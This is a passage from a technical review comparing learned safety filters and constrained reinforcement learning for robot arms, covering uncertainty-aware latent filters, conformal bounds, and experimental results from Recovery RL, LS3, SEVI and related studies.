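An exact controller keeps the car safe when it starts from any of the 250 initial states. The image-based filter missed fewer unsafe states than the filter it was compared with, but the car still hit the obstacle from 10 initial states under its backup policy. A full guarantee would have to cover both the detection of unsafe states and the backup policy's ability to avoid a collision.

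These results depend on training data that covered every kind of turn. When the data had no right turns, the filter became too cautious. A lack of data on failures is more dangerous, because the model may then predict a harmless outcome for a harmful action.

### Unfamiliar situations

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy treat any step the world model cannot predict reliably as a failure in its own right. Their method, UNISafe, trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. As in SAVED, each network predicts a range of outcomes, and disagreement between the networks shows where data is scarce.

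UNISafe separates this disagreement from ordinary randomness by calculating

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

f_k is the prediction of network k, and the entropy H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks make the same spread-out prediction, their mixture is equally spread out and u is zero. u is large when each network confidently predicts a different outcome, because the mixture is then much more spread out than the individual predictions.

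The method then replaces the safety margin ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement u exceeds the threshold ε. The reachability calculation proceeds as before, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar actions as well as known failures. If even the backup action is too unfamiliar, the robot should stop and ask for help.

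The disagreement score has to depend on the action, because a world model can predict a familiar-looking state for an unfamiliar action. In a version of the car test whose training data contained no failures, a filter built with a detector that scored only the predicted states recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe.

Seo and colleagues set ε by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold with a proven bound on its error rate. In the simulated tasks, a new recording from the same source is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps flagged as unfamiliar. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations missing from the data. The threshold still has a large effect on missed hazards. In the car test without failure data, raising it by 0.3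 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

UNISafe helps most when the data has gaps. With 1,000 expert drives that avoided the unsafe set and only 50 random ones, the original latent filter misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the original filter. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate.

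In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Across 1,000 starts, the base policy alone failed 41% of the time. The original filter reduced failures to 30%, and UNISafe reduced them to 20%. But UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter. With a base policy learned by imitation, the original filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe reduced them to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

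Seo and colleagues also tested a physical arm on the block-stacking game Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe (95% interval about 3–19%) and in 82% with the original filter (about 69–90%), even though the original filter had a more cautious threshold. Both results come from one tower layout. Seo and colleagues say that the model cannot reliably protect towers built differently, although it can detect that they are unfamiliar.

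### Confident but wrong predictions

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it did in training. The networks' predictions differ no more on the patch than elsewhere, so UNISafe's disagreement score stays below its threshold until the car crashes.

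After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. Before the next step, it searches all latent states within a certain radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. Larger recent errors increase the radius, which makes the filter more cautious.

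A method called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. The radius is the value that a share 1 − α_t of past errors stayed below, and α_t changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius (a "miss") and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set the target miss rate α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.04, and each step without one raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take α_t from 0.2 to zero, and the radius reaches a maximum that the researchers set in advance from calibration recordings. At 15 decisions per second, this takes a third of a second.

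Without the maximum, the miss rate over T steps would provably stay within 17/T of 20% for any sequence of errors. The maximum keeps the search near latent states that could be real, but it weakens the guarantee. For the simulated arm task, the theorem guarantees with at least 95% probability that misses make up no more than 30% + 17/T of the steps, which allows 47 misses in a 100-step episode. The settings for the physical arm allow 62, and the bound holds with only 75% probability.

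A miss also differs from a failure, because most large prediction errors may be harmless, while a small one could topple something. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the choice of radius but does not certify that the robot is safe. Cao and Bansal say their method offers no formal safety guarantee.

They tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When they gave the model delayed images or the wrong time step, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled, while their filter had the highest success rate.

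On a physical arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recordings in which the arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They tested four filters under three conditions, using 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each combination, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. With images ten steps out of date, the best of the other three filters made half as many rescues as theirs. The advantage is plausible, but 20 failed recordings are too few to measure its size precisely. The search more than doubled the computing time, from 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still within the 67 milliseconds available.

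The filter reacts to errors after they occur, so it may respond too late if the first bad prediction is about an action that cannot be undone.

### What the encoder leaves out

Neither method helps if the latent state lacks the information that matters. The prediction and the observation use the same latent space, so they can match perfectly even when both omit a block's tilt.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a limit on what a latent filter can distinguish. The filter classifies a proposed action using only that action and the latent state. If a stable block and a precarious one produce the same latent state, the filter must classify the same push identically for both, so it will be wrong about one of them if the push is safe for only the other. A better classifier cannot fix this. A second encoder can recover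 details that the first one dropped, but not those missing from the sensor readings.

A filter that rarely accepts dangerous actions must also refuse the safe actions it cannot distinguish from them. To measure how many, Mootz and colleagues first define a *hazard* as an action after which the backup policy could not prevent a failure. They then group similar recorded actions taken in similar latent states into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

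Suppose the recordings contain 800 safe actions and 200 hazards, in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 195 |

The overlap is 300 of the 800 safe actions, or 37.5%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse cells B and C to reject every recorded hazard, so it must refuse at least 37.5% of the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove this for any set of cells with the same counting argument.

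The theorem applies to filters that miss no recorded hazard. If the filter in the example were allowed to accept the five hazards in cell B (2.5% of all hazards), it would refuse only 12.5% of the safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size, and would be zero if every action had its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not set a minimum refusal rate for a filter that can accept some actions in a cell and refuse others.

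Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball past walls and a randomly placed block. The world model's own encoder had an overlap of 96–97%. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, with an overlap of 94–96%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had an overlap of 44–46%.

To find out why, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter using the world model's encoder classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder's latent state did not retain it. With the separate encoder, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

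Sometimes a camera cannot supply the information needed to judge safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a physical robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan in all 20.

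The researchers then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct infrared images too. Its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it acted earlier and at less consistent temperatures. The colour images still did not reveal how hot the wax was. The infrared training probably helped the model learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not exactly when to lift it.

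### A bound from held-out hazards

Conformal calibration can also limit missed hazards, provided that someone has collected examples of them. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score is at or above a threshold τ. To choose τ, engineers score n hazards that played no part in training and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted miss rate δ, they set τ to the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Then

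$$\Pr(\text{filter accepts the action}\mid\text{the action is a hazard})\ \le\ \delta$$

The proof assumes that the n old hazards and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the lowest k, so the probability of acceptance is at most k/(n + 1).

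Because k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A 5% bound requires at least 19 held-out hazards, a 1% bound requires 99, and a 0.1% bound requires 999. With 19 hazards, τ is the lowest of their scores, and a new hazard has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring below it.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an individual filter can do worse. A filter calibrated on 19 hazards has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of missing more than 10% of new ones. Calibrating on more hazards makes the miss rate more predictable. Mootz and colleagues used 598 hazards and a 2% bound, which would usually put the true miss rate between about 1% and 3%.

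The bound holds however poor the encoder is, but a poor encoder makes the filter refuse more safe actions:

| Encoder in the maze task | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

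All three filters had miss rates close to the 2% target, but the two using the first two encoders let through far more of the hazards caused by the block than the third did. The guarantee covers hazards as a group, so good performance on common hazards can hide poor performance on a rarer kind. An engineer concerned about a particular failure should calibrate separately on examples of that failure. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter. These results come from one simulated environment.

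Kim and colleagues checked a conformal bound on a physical arm. A policy tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a filter had to prevent spills. They calibrated the filter on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, rice spilled in 14% (95% interval about 6–27%), roughly meeting the target, both with a colour camera alone and with a touch sensor added. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it 60% of the time. The camera-only filter had to be much more cautious because it had less information, and allowed it 18% of the time.

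The bound applies to each proposed action, not to a whole episode. If a filter misses 5% of hazards and the base policy makes ten independent hazardous proposals in an episode, the chance that the filter accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a bound of about 0.5% per proposal and at least 199 held-out hazards. With the separate encoder's filter, 7% of maze episodes ended in a collision, compared with 48% without a filter.

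The bound also needs a backup policy that works. In the maze, this policy is to brake. In all 2,500 cases that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball was at rest after braking and touched nothing afterwards, but it can still hit a wall or the block while it brakes. Similarly, stopping an arm will not save a block that has already begun to fall. Their definition of a hazard accounts for such failures by including any push that the backup policy could not correct, even if a more skilful policy could. A weak backup policy therefore makes the safe set smaller but leaves the bound valid.

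Exchangeability is the hardest condition to satisfy. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, but the planner's actions are not random, so the bound does not formally cover them. Kim and colleagues avoided this mismatch by collecting their calibration spills with the pouring policy they later tested. Even then, a new bottle or a moved camera could invalidate the bound.

### Compared with a budget or a proof

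An expected-cost budget and a conformal bound limit different quantities, but one can be converted to the other if we know how many hazardous actions the policy proposes per episode. Suppose the base policy that lifts the green block proposes an average of two hazardous pushes per episode. If the filter accepts at most 5% of them, an average of at most 0.1 get through per episode, which meets a budget of 0.1 topples if the backup policy is reliable. If a retrained policy proposes an average of 20 hazardous pushes per episode, the same 5% bound allows an average of one through, ten times the budget.

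| | What it limits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | Average cost per episode | Training that finds a policy within the budget |
| Conformal filter | Chance of accepting a hazardous action | Held-out hazards that represent new ones, and a working backup policy |
| Shield | Violations at any step, for any base policy | A model that covers everything that can happen |

Constrained optimisation directly targets a measure an engineer may care about, such as topples per episode, but it does not prove that the finished policy meets the target. A conformal filter provides a proof from a modest number of examples, without a physics model. A shield provides the strongest guarantee of the three because it rules out violations throughout an episode, even if the base policy is untrained or keeps changing.

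Learned sets can carry guarantees over several steps if their designers assume more about the dynamics. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set in which the robot can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their method works backwards from the last step, using data to estimate the probability of staying in the set and subtracting a margin that is larger where data is scarce. They then certify the set with fresh data, because a set chosen to look safe on one dataset may look safe partly by chance.

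The proof assumes that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. This is a strong assumption for a block tipping in camera images, and Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the method only with a numerical example. The conformal bound is easier to obtain for image-based manipulation, but engineers should collect new examples of hazards and recalibrate the filter whenever they change the base policy.

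## Which approach breaks fewer constraints while a robot is learning?

A conformal bound stops holding when the policy changes, and the policy changes constantly while a robot is learning. Unless engineers have a trustworthy model for a shield, neither approach guarantees much about the first few hundred episodes, so they have to be compared by experiment.

Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, tested both approaches on the same manipulation tasks. They remain useful because most newer studies on physical arms test only one approach. The robot broke fewer constraints with the learned filter or safe set in most of these tests. That advantage shrinks, and on one task reverses, once the comparison also accounts for how often the robot succeeded or how many failures people staged beforehand for training.

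### Recovery RL: several uses for one risk critic

Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when a risk critic rates the base policy's action as too risky. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, in which any constraint violation ends the episode. In four, a point must travel past obstacles or through a maze, and one of these four provides only camera images as input. In the other two, a gripper must lift a red block from among others without tipping any of them, and in the harder version a second arm swings back and forth through the workspace.

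| Method | What it does with the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Ignores it |
| Reward penalty | Ignores it, but subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation |
| Lagrangian | Adds it to the training objective, with a weight that adjusts |
| RSPO | Adds it to the training objective, with a weight that shrinks to zero |
| RCPO | Subtracts it from the reward, with a weight that adjusts |
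| SQRL | Adds it to the objective like the Lagrangian method, and also rejects risky actions |
| Recovery RL | Switches to a backup policy when it is too high |

All seven methods use the same underlying learning algorithm, and the last five start with a risk critic pretrained on the same recordings, so differences among those five come mainly from how they use the critic. SQRL belongs to both families, so the test does not cleanly compare constrained optimisation with learned safe sets.

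Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its successes per violation, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. They averaged ten training runs per method. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method.

This ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. A robot with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, but a single violation cuts its score to 50.5. A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 50 successes and 50 violations. The separate counts are easier to interpret. On the simpler block task, Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations. With the swinging arm, at least one other method succeeded more often but had more violations.

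Results on the block tasks depended heavily on the backup policy. The successful version used a planner, while the version with a directly trained network did well at navigation but much worse on both block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

The breakdown of the remaining violations supports the idea that escaping danger was the hard part. On the simpler block task, the backup policy was already in control in 95% to 98% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or the backup policy then took the wrong actions. With the swinging arm, the share fell to 55% for the directly trained backup policy and 27% for the planner, so the critic missed many more of the dangers.

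Recovery RL was also easier to tune. On the simpler block task, it kept violations fairly low over a range of risk thresholds, while the penalty, Lagrangian and RCPO methods were sensitive to their weights. The best starting weight for the Lagrangian method ranged from 10 on the image maze to 5,000 on one of the navigation tasks. An engineer would have to find this weight by trial and error for each new task, and each trial on a physical arm could break something.

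The tuning procedure favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount and threshold to suit Recovery RL, then gave the other methods the same critic settings and tuned only their weights. A Lagrangian method might work better with a critic that looks further ahead, because it uses the critic's estimate to train a policy rather than to trigger a recovery policy.

Recovery RL was then tested on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose delicate arms make unsafe practice expensive. Using small overhead camera images, the robot had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. It was compared only with the Lagrangian and unconstrained methods, so the baselines that did best in simulation may be missing.

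Every violation on this robot happened when the backup policy had not yet taken over, so better prediction of violations would have helped more than a better backup policy. The reverse was true in the simpler block task. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the result suggests that Recovery RL can handle contact-rich tasks from images on real robots, but this task required the robot to avoid contact.

### LS3: more successes and sometimes more violations

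LS3 keeps the robot close to states from which it has succeeded before. Wilcox and colleagues compared it with a baseline that imitates successful demonstrations and then practises with a fixed penalty for violations. A fixed penalty is a much simpler form of constrained optimisation than a Lagrangian method, which they did not test. They also tested the penalty baseline with Recovery RL added, LS3 without its safe set, and AWAC, an algorithm that learns from recordings before practising.

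Two of the three simulated tasks involve manipulation, and all three use camera images. In the reaching task, a two-joint arm must bring its tip to a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the pushing task, a robot must push three blocks forward one after another without knocking any off the table. The rates below cover all training episodes, averaged over ten runs. The ratios, which the paper does not report, are its success rates divided by its violation rates.

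| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violation | Reaching: successes per violation | Pushing: success | Pushing: violation | Pushing: successes per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 0.870 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 0.648 | 0.107 | 6.1 |
| LS3 without safe set | 0.736 | 0.247 | 3.0 | 0.366 | 0.122 | 3.0 |
| Penalty | 0.502 | 0.146 | 3.4 | 0.425 | 0.033 | 12.9 |
| Penalty with Recovery RL | 0.473 | 0.142 | 3.3 | 0.466 | 0.054 | 8.6 |
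| AWAC | 0.255 | 0.398 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.138 | 0.04 |

LS3 has the best ratio on reaching, mainly because it succeeded more often. Its violation rate was 4.4 percentage points below the penalty baseline's, with a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the runs do not show that LS3 was safer per episode. On pushing, the penalty baseline had fewer violations, and the difference is much clearer, at about 4.5 standard errors.

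According to Wilcox and colleagues, the pushing result arose because methods that rarely complete the task spend less time near states where violations happen. For example, a robot that never reaches the blocks cannot push them off the table. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, reports the same problem in some pretrained policies, which never engaged an object in between half and four-fifths of their apparently safe attempts. The benchmark therefore uses *safe success*, completing the task without breaking a constraint, as its main measure.

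Exposure probably explains only part of the gap on pushing, where LS3 broke a constraint 3.2 times as often as the penalty baseline. If LS3 worked among the blocks in every episode, and the baseline did so only in the 42.5% of episodes where it succeeded, LS3 would still have had only 2.4 times as many risky episodes. The published rates are too uncertain to rule out exposure as the full explanation, and time near the table's edge would be a better measure than episodes. But failing at the task does not automatically keep a robot safe. AWAC almost never succeeded, yet it had a 13.8% violation rate.

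The ablation gives stronger evidence that the safe set itself helps. Without the safe set, LS3 still had a classifier for constraint violations, but its plans no longer had to end near past successes. Removing the safe set more than doubled the violation rate on the reaching task. On the pushing task, it cut the success rate from 65% to 37%, with no clear change in violations.

LS3's settings also affected how cautiously it explored. In the pushing task, a stricter limit on predicted violations generally led to fewer real ones. Planning too many steps ahead took the robot far from the safe set and made it unreliable. Planning only one step ahead eventually stopped it from finding better ways to push. Wilcox and colleagues settled on three steps.

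The penalty baseline had less to gain from tuning. Wilcox and colleagues tried five penalties from 1 to 20, and larger ones hurt performance without clearly reducing violations. They suspect the task already punished violations enough. A violation froze the robot until the episode ended, and the robot lost one point for every step it was short of the goal. A robot that froze at step 50 of a 150-step pushing episode therefore lost up to 100 points before any penalty was added.

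Recovery RL looks weak in this study, but its settings may have meant that its backup policy rarely ran. On reaching, its risk critic used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.7. By the critic's equation, a violation that is certain at the next step has a risk of only 0.55, so an exact critic would never call the backup policy in time. If the software counts from the following state instead, the critic would give one step of warning. However, a learned critic can trigger earlier by overestimating the risk, and these settings were the best of the three or four that Wilcox and colleagues tried. In its original test on the surgical robot, Recovery RL used the same discount with a threshold of 0.05, which gives about five steps of warning.

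LS3's advantage is clearer in the physical test. A da Vinci robot had to guide the end of a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle, which required predicting how the rest of the cable would bend. Over three runs, LS3 broke fewer constraints than the penalty baseline, with or without Recovery RL, even while improving on its demonstrations. Neither version of the baseline learned the task.

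### Newer results on physical arms

Neither study included the Lagrangian variants that reduce overshoot, such as PID control, so the 2020 result shows only that Recovery RL beat one simple Lagrangian method. The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. In simulated insertion and assembly, *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) found that the constrained optimiser FOCOPS outperformed both CPO and a PID Lagrangian method on every task.

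Progress on this comparison has been slow partly because researchers usually test safe learning on other kinds of robots. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) note in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that most current work uses Safety-Gymnasium, whose simulated robots roll or walk. Work on physical arms often uses other safety methods. For example, the arm in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on hand-written geometric rules. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) applies a Lagrangian method to eight manipulation tasks, but its constraint keeps the policy close to a human operator's corrections and does not limit damage.

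The most direct recent test is in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026). A Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it in without entering forbidden areas around a motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method trained from scratch on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions, starting with 50 successful demonstrations. Shithil and Liu counted violations throughout each session and then tested the final policy 50 times.

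| Method | Violations per session (mean ± standard deviation) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no protection | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| SAC, no protection | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
| SAC with a fixed constraint penalty | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Ordinary risk critic with backup policy | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk only | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

SERL and SAC are reinforcement-learning methods without a safety filter. On this task, a simple penalty worked about as well as an ordinary risk critic with a backup policy. The large improvement came from also rejecting actions whose risk the critic could not estimate reliably. All the filters used the same backup policy, so the difference in results comes from when each filter switched to it.

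SEVI measures this uncertainty with a single network, which is faster than comparing several. For each action, the network outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, ν, α and β. The uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here β/(α − 1) is the expected noise in the training targets, and ν acts like the number of examples the estimate is based on. The formula resembles the squared standard error of an average, which shrinks as the sample grows. The backup policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. On the USB task, one check took 2.6 milliseconds, and 8.2 milliseconds for a group of five networks.

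In two simulated tasks, the ordinary risk critic did lead to fewer violations than the penalty, with 220 instead of 281 when the robot pulled a block from a stack and 358 instead of 410 when it moved a nut onto a peg. SEVI reduced them further, to 154 and 310. Shithil and Liu do not report how many attempts succeeded during training, so there is no way to calculate successes per violation, as there is for LS3. However, SEVI's higher final success rates suggest that it did not become safer by avoiding the task.

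SEVI still offers no guarantee. On recordings from the familiar USB setup, its critic detected 82% of unsafe attempts. With new objects nearby and different cable layouts, the detection rate fell to 57%.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already partly works and improves it on the robot. The method, FARL, uses a world model to predict failures over the next few steps and switches to a backup policy if the predicted risk is too high. The team tested it on a Franka arm in three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Over 50 training episodes per task, FARL reduced failures by an average of 73% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. The robot results count failed steps, so one long failure can add more to the total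 than several short ones.

In simulation, Li and colleagues replaced FARL's world model with the risk critic from Recovery RL. Failed episodes rose from 879 to 1,687 in the football task and from 3,393 to 4,234 in the fragile-object task. Predicting future states with a world model seems to help most when objects keep moving after contact, as a rolling ball does.

Replacing FARL's trained backup policy with a planner also increased failures, to 2,023 in the football task. In Recovery RL, however, the planner worked much better than the trained backup policy at lifting blocks. The results may differ because FARL's backup policy learned from 120 demonstrations of how to escape danger, while Recovery RL's learned only from the critic's risk estimates. Good examples of escapes may matter more than whether the backup is a planner or a trained network.

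Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policies with CPO and two other constrained optimisers, but they report only the rewards, which were far lower than FARL's. The experiment suggests that these optimisers can ruin a pretrained policy. It does not show which approach breaks fewer constraints, because a policy that can no longer push may also have stopped breaking them.

Constrained optimisation has had some success on hardware. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, a method that trains a policy across varied simulations, then adapts it on a real robot while limiting changes to its most important parameters. The method kept average safety costs under control in the tested conditions.

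### Keeping a budget from the first episode

Methods with constraint guarantees have a much clearer advantage when their shield is valid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations in five training runs on each of two simulated tasks, using a filter that checks each action by simulating what follows. The air-hockey arm described earlier had almost no violations on hardware, with constraints that depended only on its own joints.

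Some newer methods aim for a guarantee without knowing the dynamics exactly. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduce, combines a cost budget with a fallback. It starts with a cautious policy that already meets the budget, perhaps from simulation or recordings. Before each action, it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q_c is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over. As the robot collects data and its model improves, Q_c needs a smaller safety margin, and the new policy can act more freely.

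Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps expected cost within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes a starting policy that is safe under every plausible model, known limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change, and correctly calibrated model uncertainty. The second condition is hard to meet when contact is abrupt, such as when a gripper strikes a block.

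Their hardware test used a small race car, not an arm. Across five runs, the car roughly doubled its starting policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also gives a high-probability guarantee for all of training, by requiring the robot's plans to satisfy the constraints under several sampled models of the dynamics at once.

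### Failures that happen before the count begins

Nearly all these totals start when the robot begins to practise, so they exclude the earlier failures that are often needed to train a learned filter. In the Recovery RL study, every method with a risk critic received the same recordings, so leaving them out does not distort the comparison among those methods. It does make them look better relative to the reward penalty, which used no recordings.

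In the LS3 study, counting the deliberately staged violations changes the result. For the reaching task, Wilcox and colleagues recorded 50 episodes that broke the constraint on purpose. The penalty baseline didn't need these episodes because it learned only from successful demonstrations. During training, LS3 had about 0.044 fewer violations per episode than the baseline, or 11 fewer over 250 episodes. At that rate, LS3 would need more than 1,100 episodes to offset the 50 staged violations.

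Failures recorded to set up a method also count on physical arms. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed attempts to set SEVI's thresholds, in addition to those that trained its critic. SEVI prevented about 22 more violations per three-hour session than the fixed penalty, so it needed more than two sessions to offset the threshold data alone. For FARL, operators apparently recorded 40 to 80 failures per task before a training run of 50 episodes, so the recordings may contain as many failures as the unprotected robot could have had during training.

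A staged failure can do much less damage than an accidental one because an operator can move the arm slowly, use a plastic cup instead of a glass one, and stop before the arm strains a joint. This advantage is smaller if the filter needs examples of hard impacts to learn what to avoid.

The filter may also need far fewer examples than researchers usually provide. On the simpler block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps, a twentieth of the full set. Those steps would contain about 18 violations if the rate were the same as in the full set. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 steps.

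## Which approach better guards a policy that is already trained?

Constrained optimisation makes a robot safer by changing its policy, so it cannot protect a trained policy that must stay unchanged, or a person steering the arm by remote control. Engineers can add a safety filter to either one. To prevent collisions, the filter can be a geometric shield. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) uses the kind of reachable-space check described earlier to protect people near a Franka arm. *VLPSA* (2026) maps the occupied space around the arm and keeps every link out of it. In one demonstration on a cluttered table, the filtered arm picked up a banana without touching anything else, while the unfiltered policy hit several objects.

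One cannot predict from geometry whether a nudged block will fall or an open bag will spill. For tasks with these risks, researchers have mostly compared learned filters with one another.

### The block-lifting test in full

Nakamura and colleagues tested the penalised block-lifting policy described earlier, which they had trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains policies inside a world model. They ran it from 50 random block positions, first alone and then with each of two filters. One was their latent safety filter, which uses a reachability value. The other used the risk critic from SQRL, at two thresholds. They trained both filters in the same world model with the same failure classifier. The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson intervals.

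| Filter | Toppled a red block | Lifted the green block safely | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% (24–50%) | 64% (50–76%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 28% (17–42%) | 68% (54–79%) | 4% (1–13%) |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 22% (13–35%) | 8% (3–19%) | 70% (56–81%) |
| Reachability filter | 20% (11–33%) | 80% (67–89%) | 0% (0–7%) |

The only conclusion the sample clearly supports is that the risk critic at 0.05 kept the arm from finishing its task. The differences in toppled blocks are much less certain. The reachability filter had 10 violations and the risk critic at 0.1 had 14, a gap that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.35). At 0.05, the risk critic had 11. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 28% would take about 450 trials per filter. Even the improvement over the unfiltered policy falls just short of the usual significance level.

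Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the risk critic is extremely sensitive to its threshold. However, they report two thresholds for the risk critic and only one for their own filter, which was set less cautiously. By the conversion given earlier, the critic's thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 correspond to reachability thresholds of about 0.8 and 0.9, while their filter used 0.4. A reachability filter set to 0.9 might have stalled the arm too. But the more cautious critic should have toppled fewer blocks and did not, which slightly favours the reachability filter.

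Both filters belong to the learned family, so the result is not a defeat for constrained optimisation, even though the paper calls SQRL a constrained-MDP baseline. The original SQRL trains the task policy with a Lagrange multiplier, but Nakamura and colleagues left that part out. They trained the critic alongside a policy that only minimises risk, and switched to that policy whenever the critic's estimate was too high. The only element close to constrained optimisation is the fixed penalty in the base policy's reward, and the test does not show how a policy trained with a cost budget would have performed.

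### An open bag of sweets

The physical test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles lying on a table. Any sweet that fell out counted as a failure. The world model learned from the 1,300 recordings described earlier, including the 150 deliberate spills. Neither of the arm's two cameras could show where the sweets were inside the bag.

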